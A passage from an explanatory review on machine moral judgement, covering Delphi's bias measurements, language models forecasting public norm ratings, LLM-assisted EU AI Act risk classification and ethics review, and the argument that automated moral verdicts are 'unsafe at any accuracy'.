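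AI2 responded by adding filters, disclaimers and checkboxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. The researchers warned that they did not intend the model or demonstration "to be used for providing moral advice", as Nautilus reported in *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*. They also acknowledged that Delphi probably reflects the views of majority groups in the United States, in a statement that Dazed quoted in *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*.

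Choi thought it irrational of people to treat Delphi as a would-be moral authority, since teaching a child right from wrong doesn't make the child an authority either. That is true of a child, but Delphi was named after an oracle and took questions from the public, which gave people some reason to see it that way. Allen and Karlan worried more about well-meaning visitors than about pranksters, since people who aren't trying to break the system may never see its faults. A developer who types in one description of a product, gets "it's okay" and stops there may miss them too.

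### The failures its makers measured

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The error rate was highest, at 6.07%, for groups defined by wealth or class, including homeless people and, less often, rich people.

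Some of this disagreement may come from treating the statement as a fact rather than an ideal. In many places poor people don't enjoy all these rights in practice, and a model trained on descriptions of the world could reject the statement for that reason. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. The remaining errors included some about homeless people and people from North Korea.

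A low error rate on the rights test does not rule out offensive answers elsewhere. Delphi made no errors on sexual orientation in this test, but one of its worst answers in the public demonstration was on that subject. That answer came from a feature for comparing two statements, which AI2 later removed, and the rights test does not include comparisons between groups.

The researchers also found that Delphi's judgements about other cultures are only sometimes accurate. It correctly classifies a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it classifies eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. They conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions.

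### Adding principles from above

Allen and Karlan also complained that the 2021 preprint dismissed the use of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of scholarship on why machine morality needs both principles and examples. Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, similarly objects that a model built only from people's judgements depends on luck in which judgements it receives. The journal version incorporates much of this criticism. It cites the earlier work, argues for combining principles with examples and reports two attempts to do so.

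For the first, the researchers selected 78,131 questions that people had asked the public demonstration, most of them about gender, race and other social identities. At least three annotators checked each of Delphi's answers and corrected the bad ones. The researchers added these corrections to the training data to produce Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The method works, but the researchers applied principle only in choosing the topics. The corrections are still crowdworkers' opinions, so Olson's objection applies to them too.

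Principles play a more direct part in the second system, Delphi-Hybrid. It handles a question in four steps:

1. It splits the situation into parts and generates paraphrases. "Mass genocide for greater good" yields "mass genocide", "achieve a greater good" and several rewordings of the whole.
2. It collects a verdict on each from Delphi. It also collects verdicts from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". A second language model infers likely consequences of the act, which help to determine which rules apply.
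3. It links any two verdicts that contradict each other.
4. It drops some verdicts to reduce the contradictions, and the majority of those left decides.

In the genocide example, Delphi's verdict on the original wording was neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases were negative. The rules' verdicts were also negative, and so was the final answer. The system keeps all the intermediate verdicts, so a person can see which ones produced the answer, unlike with Delphi alone.

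The choice of verdicts to drop is a small optimisation problem. Let x_i be 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and let w_i be the verdict's weight. The system maximises

Σ w_i x_i + Σ x_ij

where the second sum runs over the contradicting pairs, and x_ij can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two verdicts. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts, and those of the rules, have a weight of 1.

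Suppose Delphi approves of an act and two paraphrases of it, and a single verdict from the rule "do not kill" contradicts all three. Keeping all four verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. Dropping the rule's verdict scores 9 for the remaining verdicts and 3 for the resolved contradictions, or 12, so the system drops it. In practice one principle can contribute several verdicts, which makes it harder to outvote. Still, principles in this system only add votes, whereas Rawls wanted them to be able to overturn a popular belief.

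Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public demonstration and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank items. An answer to a difficult question counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of five annotators, so the gain means that the rules helped the system agree with most annotators. If a rule had led the system to reject a prejudice that most annotators shared, its answer would have counted as a mistake.

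### Does any of this carry over to AI?

The Norm Bank covers relationships, work, money, health, pets and much else, but Jiang and colleagues' chart of its topics has no category for AI. A few of its 1.7 million examples may well mention a robot or a voice assistant. They report no test of Delphi on uses of AI, and no published successor seems to have been trained on such cases.

Delphi will give a verdict on AI anyway. The Verge entered "using AI to make moral judgements about human behavior" and got "It's bad". GeekWire asked whether it was a good idea to teach artificial intelligence right from wrong, and the answer was yes. Both answers sound sensible, but they might have been the same if the prompts had not mentioned AI, because people disapprove of judging others and approve of teaching right from wrong.

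Other researchers have used Delphi to steer a game-playing agent away from harmful actions and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues themselves had Delphi choose among sentences proposed by a story-writing model, and readers rated the resulting stories as kinder and fairer. These applications rely on the assumption that what is wrong for a person is wrong for a machine. That assumption is reasonable for cruelty or theft, but it doesn't account for objections to a machine doing a job at all, such as those that participants in the study by Mun and colleagues raised against an AI schoolteacher.

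Delphi and the survey by Eriksson and colleagues are both public, so a direct check would take little work. It would involve running the survey's 80 AI uses through Delphi and counting how often its verdict falls on the same side of neutral as the mean rating. The result would need a baseline, because people disliked most of the items and a model that condemned everything would do fairly well. A more precise test would copy the design of the 259 composed situations and change only who acts, for example by comparing "a caseworker decides who qualifies for benefits" with "an AI decides who qualifies for benefits". If people rate the AI version lower but Delphi's verdict doesn't change, the company with the benefits interviewer would know that the verdict didn't take into account that an AI was doing the task.

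## Asking general language models what people would judge

Delphi needed 1.7 million labelled examples. Some psychologists argue that nobody has to collect such a set any more, because general language models have already learned enough from ordinary text to estimate what people would judge. People often write about what they approve of and object to, in novels, advice columns and complaints, and a model trained on this text learns these patterns. If that is right, the company with the benefits interviewer could describe its product to a chatbot, ask what average rating American adults would give it, and have a forecast in seconds.

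Language models have also predicted people's responses outside morality. Bickley describes a *Nature* study, led by the psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 estimated how people would respond in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its estimates correlated strongly with the real results.

### An early correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with average human ratings of 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios concern human conduct, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from being hit by a car. After GPT-3.5 was given 16 rated examples, its ratings of the rest correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. The researchers also checked that it had not simply memorised the scenarios.

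Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the comparison on 30 of the scenarios with four language models and new human raters, who used a scale from −4 to +4. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, but they dropped sharply when the researchers reworded the scenarios. However, none of the 30 human averages lies between −1.9 and +2.3, so a program that outputs +1 for every good deed and −1 for every bad one would also reach 0.99. The models may therefore have done no more than separate good deeds from bad ones on these scenarios.

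The full set of 464 may contain more borderline cases. Developers need forecasts for those cases, because they can already predict that the public will object to obvious cruelty.

### 555 everyday scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. It combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or belching in church. None involves AI. In January 2023, 555 American participants each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and many averages fell in the middle of the scale.

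The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario on this scale, and to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give". They asked for up to two decimals and no comments. They also explained how to read the descriptions, so that "writing on a bus" would mean writing while riding the bus, not scribbling on its side. Because a language model's answer can vary between runs, they ran the prompt five times for each scenario and averaged the answers.

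GPT-4.5 explained 89% of the variance in the human averages. In August 2025 the team put the same questions to three newer models:

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error (0–9 scale) | Participants it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-5 has the highest R² but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because R² here is the squared correlation, which measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the real averages, not whether they are at the right level. The five invented uses of AI in a benefits office have mean ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Forecasts of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 would have a squared correlation of 1, although each is one point too high. The stricter formula for R², which compares the squared errors with those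 from always guessing the mean, would give 0.5.

The correlation matters more than the level to a company that wants to rank ten draft designs. The level also matters if the company wants to know whether the public will rate a design above neutral. A consistent error in level is easy to correct with real ratings of some similar items. The company can fit a straight line, m = a + b × g, where g is the model's forecast and m is the actual mean rating, and use it to adjust new forecasts. In the invented case, b is 1 and a is −1.

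### Where the forecasts went wrong

Some forecasts were very far off, even though the average error was below one point. Six of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors are below, with the other models' errors on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Scenario | Human mean | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
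| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −1.51 | −4.08 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +1.97 | +3.30 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +1.54 | +2.18 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.96 | −2.75 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −4.86 | −5.74 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the forecasts for reading in church are low because they reflect private reading that disturbs the service, while people think of hymns and scripture. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. Films and books may often show couples kissing in the back row but rarely show the people sitting near them. The researchers call these explanations speculative.

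The phrase "reading in church" leaves raters to imagine the rest of the situation, and descriptions of AI systems can do the same. If a company's description of its AI interviewer leaves out who makes the final decision, a language model may fill the gap differently than a survey panel would.

Asking several models reduces error less than it would if their errors were independent. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so when one forecast is too low, the others tend to be too low as well. Running the same model five times helps even less, because that only averages out the random variation in its answers.

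### What it means to beat every participant

GPT-4.5's forecasts were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the forecasts to match, they were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the model was estimating the mean, while each participant gave a personal rating. Suppose again that 58 people rate a use of AI at 5, 27 rate it at 2 and 15 rate it at 1, for a mean of 3.59. All 100 of them are at least 1.4 points away from the mean, though none of them has made a mistake. A program that always outputs 4 would miss the mean by 0.41, closer than any of the participants, without any information about the use.

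Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that someone who rates a behaviour's appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm, and so is also estimating what others think. That is plausible for belching in church but much less so for letting an AI decide who gets benefits, since a person who objects to that is giving an opinion and may know that others disagree. A fairer comparison would ask people to guess the average too, which the researchers propose as future work.

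For a developer, a small panel is a more useful rival than a single person. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the average of n people should miss the full survey's average by about

0.8 × √(2.1²/n + 0.32²)

where 0.32 is the typical sampling error in the survey's own averages. With n = 7 this comes to 0.68, the same as GPT-4.5's error. On this rough estimate, the model's forecast is worth about as much as asking seven people. That is a bargain for screening dozens of early ideas, but a panel becomes more accurate as it grows, and nobody can enlarge the model's panel by asking it again.

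### Do larger models agree more with people?

If models learn moral judgements from text, larger models should learn more of them. Takemoto (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, using 75 model configurations with between 270 million and a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The questions came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, so they concern an AI system's own conduct.

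Takemoto generated up to 10,000 dilemmas for each model and measured how strongly nine factors affected its choices. One factor is age. If a model spares a character 70% of the time when the character is young and 40% of the time when the character is old, the effect of age is 0.30. The nine effects together form a profile, and the millions of human answers give a profile of the same kind. The distance between the two is

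D = √(sum of (a_k − h_k)²)

where a_k is the model's effect for factor k and h_k is the human one. A smaller D means closer agreement.

Distance from people's judgments fell with model size S roughly in proportion to S^−0.10. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason before answering were also closer to people, and reasoning helped small models the most. After adjusting for size, Takemoto found that newer models did no better than older ones, but 95% of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates by outsiders.

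The result supports the idea that models pick up moral preferences from general training, though they improve slowly as they get larger. It doesn't settle how well they predict people's judgments, because Takemoto compared the models' own choices with people's. A model that refuses to put a young life before an old one might still correctly predict that most people would.

### Why the Delphi team found the opposite

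In the original Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score on the Norm Bank that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But Dillion and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 outperformed Delphi on their 464 scenarios.

The different tasks partly explain these results. The Norm Bank test favoured Delphi, which had been trained on verdicts in the same style. Dillion and colleagues wanted ratings on a numerical scale and gave GPT-3.5 examples of them. This put Delphi at a disadvantage because its verdicts fall into three classes, so murder and lying both count as "wrong" even though their ratings on a scale can be far apart.

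The scoring method matters too. A forecast that lands just on the wrong side of neutral counts as a complete failure when measuring accuracy, but it barely affects a correlation. The models also come from different generations. GPT-3 dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and even the GPT-4 in the later version of the Delphi paper is older than any model Strimling and colleagues tested.

None of these studies gives Delphi and a recent general model the same test in the same format, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes.

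### Forecasting ratings of AI uses

No published study seems to have asked a language model for the average rating of each item on a list of AI uses. The survey data and the method for such a study both exist, and Kimmo Eriksson has worked with both. He is the first author of the survey of 100 AI items and a member of Strimling's team.

The closest test is the simulated European survey by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, which covers eight uses of AI at work, including recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal. All four models underestimated the approval of the 12,583 real respondents, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. That would be roughly 0.5 to 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, enough to move many uses from acceptable to unacceptable.

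The same models did better on general attitudes to AI and digital technology. GPT-4.1 mini was only 0.02 points too low on those, compared with 0.27 on the workplace uses. A correction that works for one kind of question may therefore fail for another, so a line fitted to ratings of manners may not fix a company's forecasts about AI. Conventional statistical models trained on other respondents' answers got the average almost exactly right, but they were trained on thousands of answers to the same questions, which no developer has for a new product.

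D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had the models imitate people one at a time, whereas Strimling and colleagues asked for the average directly. Imitation has also done badly on broader questions. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) find that synthetic surveys estimate the American public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. Asking for the average directly might avoid some of these errors, but that remains untested for uses of AI.

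People's judgements of AI uses may be harder to predict than their judgements of everyday conduct. Dillion and colleagues suspect that models predict moral judgements well because so many depend on features that are obvious from a description, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. They found GPT-3.5 less reliable where intuitions compete. It rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and it failed to predict their disapproval of coaches who root for the opposing team. An AI that interviews benefits applicants may save them weeks of waiting and still offend people, even though its description mentions no wrongdoer or injury.

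The company could measure the problem for itself by surveying a dozen comparable AI uses and checking a model's forecasts against the answers.

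## Using language models to review AI projects before release

A language model may help the company review the benefits interviewer even if it predicts public opinion badly. Before anyone decides whether to release the interviewer, somebody has to work out who might use it, what could go wrong and which laws apply. Developers often skip this work. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 32,000 model cards, the documents that accompany published models, in which only 17 to 23% had anything in the sections on intended uses and on risks. Several research groups therefore want a model to do the preparatory work and people to make the decision.

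### Risk classes, harms and verdicts

The preparatory work includes finding the system's legal risk class. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems if they meet requirements that include human oversight, activity logs and technical documentation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that covers education, law enforcement and public services, or because it is part of a product, such as an MRI scanner, that is already subject to other EU safety rules. The list includes AI that determines who qualifies for public benefits. Most systems that are neither banned nor high-risk face few requirements or none.

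The company can't learn from that class whether its own interviewer treats people well. Legislators assessed whole categories of use in the abstract, and according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act leaves part of the concrete assessment to the companies that provide or deploy a system. A list of harms is more specific and might include the interviewer misunderstanding applicants with a speech impairment. Deciding whether shorter waiting times justify that risk still takes a moral judgement, which supporters of the modest approach leave to people, partly because someone has to answer for the decision.

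The three also differ in how anyone could check them. A court can rule on a risk class. Reviewers can check whether each harm on a list is plausible, but they have no complete list to show which harms are missing. People disagree about what would count as an error in a moral judgement.

### From one technology to 138 classified uses

Herdel and colleagues tried the approach on facial recognition, using GPT-4 with written instructions and no further training. It works in four steps:

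1. A first prompt gives GPT-4 the role of a senior specialist and asks for uses of the technology in 46 areas of life. For each use, GPT-4 has to state the area, the purpose, the technical capability, who operates the system and who is subject to it. One example is a school that takes attendance by matching students' faces with a database.
2. GPT-4 labels each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely and gives a reason.
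3. A second prompt supplies the AI Act and gives GPT-4 the role of an experienced judge. It expands the short entry into a description of a hypothetical system, then classifies the system as prohibited, high risk, or limited or low risk.
4. GPT-4 quotes the relevant passage of the Act and explains its choice, so that a person can check it.

The list of areas keeps GPT-4 from naming only the best-known uses. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and labelled eight of them unlikely, including the detection of plant diseases, which doesn't involve faces. It classified 10 of the 138 as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk.

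For comparison, the researchers read 97 articles on facial recognition and found 75 different uses. GPT-4's list covered 72 of them, although the matching was generous. For example, detecting fatigue in general counted as the same use as detecting it in drivers. Another 16 uses on GPT-4's list, such as identifying illegal loggers, had no match in a search of three million papers.

### What the 94.5% accuracy means

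Three compliance experts classified each use, and the majority answer counted as correct. GPT-4 gave that answer for 94.5% of uses. The experts agreed much less with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two figures are compatible because the experts saw GPT-4's class and reasoning before they answered. Suppose each expert rejects the class on 15% of uses, independently of the others. At least two of three then reject it on

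3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6%

of uses. GPT-4 would score 94%, and the experts' kappa would be roughly 0.5. The chance that any one expert agrees with GPT-4 is then 85%, and it might be lower still if the experts had to classify the uses from scratch. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have defaulted to the labels in front of them.

Some experts also seem to have answered a moral question instead of the legal one. GPT-4 classified police identification of suspects in video footage as high risk rather than prohibited, because the Act's ban covers identification in real time. Two experts wanted it prohibited because it could violate privacy. The third wanted it in the lowest class because it helps the police. Under the majority rule, GPT-4's answer counted as an error, although its legal reasoning looks sound.

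The study also included 12 AI developers, who did not see GPT-4's risk classes. They mostly thought the uses were slightly or moderately risky for society, while GPT-4 had put 55% of the uses in the top two classes. Compliance experts found the tool directly useful. Developers were less sure, since they usually receive a product idea that someone else has chosen. One said that most colleagues treat risk as "more of an afterthought".

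### Tests on other uses

*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same method to AI in phones and wearable devices. Three of its four researchers had also worked on ExploreGen, so it is not an independent replication. Two of the researchers classified all 138 generated uses, and GPT-4's classifications matched theirs for 85%. An outside compliance expert reviewed the disputed uses and sided with the researchers.

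In all the errors described, GPT-4 rated high-risk uses as low risk, for example when they affected vulnerable groups or the workings of government. The collection had 80 high-risk uses and GPT-4 made about 21 errors, so it missed roughly a quarter of the uses that most needed a lawyer's attention.

Nine people with legal backgrounds then checked the same classes while seeing GPT-4's answers. This time the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 128 of the 138 uses, or 93%. Seeing the answers probably made some of them more likely to agree, though they may also have known the Act less well than the researchers.

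GPT-4 also had to identify the benefits of each use by matching it to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health or clean water. The two researchers agreed with 61% of its answers, but agreement with the legal raters was only 38%. The method lists risks and benefits side by side but doesn't calculate a balance between them. Many high-risk uses, such as monitoring the health of elderly people, also had clear benefits, and Constantinides and colleagues offer a checklist to keep developers from abandoning a use merely because of its risk class.

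A Greek group with no connection to ExploreGen ran the nearest thing to an independent test. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, turned the Act's rules into flowcharts by hand and had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit the four classes. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, then retrieved relevant articles of the Act and classified each scenario:

| Class | Scenarios | Share of these the model found (recall) | Share of the model's uses of this label that were right (precision) |
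|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| High risk | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The model classified 71% of scenarios correctly overall. In most of its errors, it labelled a minimal-risk system as limited risk, a distinction ExploreGen doesn't make. If the two lowest classes are merged, the table implies an accuracy between 87% and 92%, close to the results for GPT-4. But the "right" class here is the one the first model was instructed to write a scenario for, and Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the data. One high-risk scenario, a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, could belong in the prohibited class.

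The models in all three studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may well make fewer errors. Determining a system's risk class is only the first legal step. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests models on the next step, assessing whether a high-risk system meets its obligations.

### Learning harms from the news

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) trained models to list harms that journalists had reported. They collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news sites and used GPT-3.5 to extract a neutral description of the technology from each article, along with any negative impacts it mentioned. This produced 37,689 description-impact pairs, 32,035 of which they used to train GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model. They also prompted GPT-4 and another version of Mistral-7B, without this training,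 to write one negative impact for a given description.

The researchers then graded the answers to 514 held-out descriptions for coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility. All of GPT-4's answers described negative impacts, and 99% were rated "very plausible". Of the trained Mistral-7B's answers, 9% did not describe a negative impact, but 96% of the rest were rated very plausible.

GPT-4 named a narrower range of harms than the two trained models, which both covered all ten categories. A quarter of the harms it named were economic, compared with a tenth in the news sample, and none concerned the safety of autonomous systems or the difficulty of recognising AI-generated content. This gap is small, however, because those two categories make up only about 16 of the 514 news examples. Each model also gave only one harm per description, and GPT-4 might have covered the missing categories if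 asked for twenty.

Grading the items on a list for plausibility can't show whether the list leaves out something important. Comparing the list with news coverage helps, but the news has gaps too. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that their news categories did not include alienation or loss of agency, though researchers write about both. A benefits applicant who never gets to speak to a person might mention those first.

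### Concerns that researchers write down

Researchers' statements about their own work are another possible source. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) compiled EthiCon, a collection of 1,580 ethics statements from papers on language technology. Two of the researchers marked the concerns in each statement. Four open models, given instructions but no training for the task, then had to list the same concerns. They scored between 0.81 and 0.83, or up to 0.87 when choosing from a fixed list. The score measures how close the models' words were in meaning to the researchers', so 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the concerns were right.

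The models tended to list too many concerns and often overlooked the word "no". In one statement, the writers foresaw no significant harm and said their work protected privacy, but three of the four models listed privacy as a concern.

Reviewing a new product is harder, because these models only had to find concerns that someone had already written down. More than a third of the papers declared none. Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, recruited through social media and mailing lists, and found that the public has different concerns. About a quarter of the participants who did not work in the field mentioned unemployment, compared with about ten of the 1,580 statements. A model trained on such statements might never flag that the benefits interviewer would replace caseworkers.

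### Pre-screening for ethics boards

Universities and hospitals have boards that review research on human participants before it starts. These boards mostly judge medical and behavioural studies, not AI products, but some ethicists want them to use language models in a similar way. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models trained on a board's past decisions and able to look up its policies and local rules. The models would check applications for missing information and contradictions, do a preliminary analysis and point out where the board had decided similar cases differently. Board members would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision.

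The case for using language models in ethics review rests on delays and inconsistency in human review. Review boards often treat similar studies differently and seldom have a searchable record of their decisions. Many are also short of staff, and Seah says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that some American offices consist of one person.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede that board members may stop thinking hard about an application if they believe a model has already reviewed it, and that they could lose the skill over the years. They also concede that delegating even part of the work may look like giving up moral responsibility. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports that critics also worry about bias and how commercial review boards would use the technology. Training on past decisions makes the bias problem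 worse in one respect, because a board that has long overlooked a risk would get an assistant that overlooks it too.

Measured results are still modest. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had two models extract key facts from Japanese research documents, ten times each. GPT-4o got the study's aims and background fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 did so in three; the other runs were partly right. Both models were right every time about the study's design and its risks and benefits. GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in every run when given a detailed prompt, but listed between three and eight with an ordinary prompt. A single assessor graded the answers, and nobody compared them with a real board's review.

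*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim on using a language model to help review consent forms when researchers want to reuse a trial's data. Many existing apps seem poorly suited to ethics review. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary study of 42 apps for ethics-board applications. Only four were specifically trained for the purpose, and only five could describe what a board does and what informed consent normally requires.

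### Missed harms and false alarms

Accuracy gives equal weight to two errors with different consequences. If a model wrongly classifies the benefits interviewer as low risk, the company may release the interviewer without the human oversight the law requires, and applicants may lose money they are entitled to. If the model wrongly classifies a harmless reminder service as high risk, the company pays for an unnecessary legal check or drops a useful product.

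A company can instead weigh them by cost. Let p be the probability that a use is high risk, M the cost of missing a high-risk use and F the cost of a false alarm. Sending the use to a lawyer is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should send every use with more than about a 5% chance of being high risk for review.

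In the study of phones and wearables, GPT-4 missed about 21 high-risk uses. Sending all 138 uses to a lawyer would have caught them but would also have led to 57 unnecessary checks on low-risk uses. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as a check, the company would have done better to ignore GPT-4's classifications, even though they were 85% accurate.

It is also usually better for a model to list too many harms than too few, because a reviewer can cross out a silly suggestion in seconds but may never think of a harm the model left out. But people stop reading carefully when most warnings are false, and one developer in the ExploreGen study felt overwhelmed by the list of 138 uses.

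The company could test whether its reviewers still read carefully by planting a few mislabeled systems among the model's real results each month and counting how many the reviewers catch. Constantinides and colleagues used a similar check in their survey. They included a social scoring system labeled "low risk" and discarded the answers of anyone who failed to correct the label.

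## The case against automating moral verdicts

Supporters of AI-assisted review leave the final moral judgement to people. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that people must make it, because no model should issue moral verdicts at all. They mainly criticise Delphi, so their examples mostly concern human conduct, but their argument applies to any model that answers "Is this acceptable?" with a yes or a no. If they are right, the company with the benefits interviewer shouldn't let such a model decide whether to release it, even if the model had matched public opinion on every earlier product.

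### The argument, premise by premise

Talat and colleagues start with what training can achieve. Training a model like Delphi on situations s and judgements j minimises the loss

−Σ log p(j | s)

where p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual judgement. Suppose 58 of 100 annotators call the benefits interviewer acceptable, and let p be the model's probability for "acceptable". The average loss on this item is −0.58 log p − 0.42 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.58. So even ideal training only reproduces the poll. Talat and colleagues conclude that such a model can at best copy the people who supplied its labels, as they thought at the time. (They also doubt that Delphi's labels are representative, or always about morality.)

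Critics also deny that an average of opinions amounts to an ethical system. Moral answers can't be checked by measurement. In a famous contest, visitors' average guess of an ox's weight came very close, but anyone could confirm that with a scale. Majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those prejudices as correct answers. Societies gave up slavery because some people dissented from the majority, and those dissenters would have been outliers in an average taken early enough.

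Talat and colleagues argue that verdicts are still normative when they are called descriptive. To call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it, so the output "It's wrong" is normative whatever the program's builders intended. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi's training data a moral textbook for machines, and Talat and colleagues reply, "Descriptive models do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions."

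A model also can't be held accountable for its verdicts. Each crowdworker could defend their own labels, but none of them controls how Delphi uses them. Suppose a model rates the benefits interviewer acceptable, and the interviewer then turns down a woman because it misinterprets her stutter. The annotators who judged whether it's wrong to lie to a friend are hardly to blame, and the company can blame the model.

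The last premise is that automated verdicts prevent debate. People work out what is right by arguing, which requires them to see which norm someone has applied and to object to it. Delphi doesn't show them the norm or let them object to it. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy", because the majority's opinion prevails even though nobody has voted on it or can argue with it.

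This premise is the weakest. Delphi's public demonstration started a lot of debate, partly because its mistakes were visible. The worry is more convincing when a verdict is used inside another product and nobody outside the company knows that a model produced it.

### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

Talat and colleagues call models that automate moral verdicts "unsafe at any accuracy". Even at 100% accuracy, Delphi would reproduce its annotators' judgments, including their prejudices, and nobody would be accountable for its verdicts. People might also check those verdicts less.

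Critics of automated moral verdicts propose that developers instead build specific safeguards into their systems and use models to assist people who make decisions. Such safeguards would work like seat belts, which save lives without understanding ethics.

The comparison works less well for systems that act constantly. A chatbot can't wait for a person to approve each of millions of replies, and whether to help with a request is often a moral question. Jiang and colleagues defend their project by arguing that regulation and human supervision can't fully keep up with the speed and scale of modern AI. That is a serious argument for automating judgments about a system's own conduct, but it gives little support for automating the decision to release the system, which a company makes once and can spend months on.

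### Describing without endorsing

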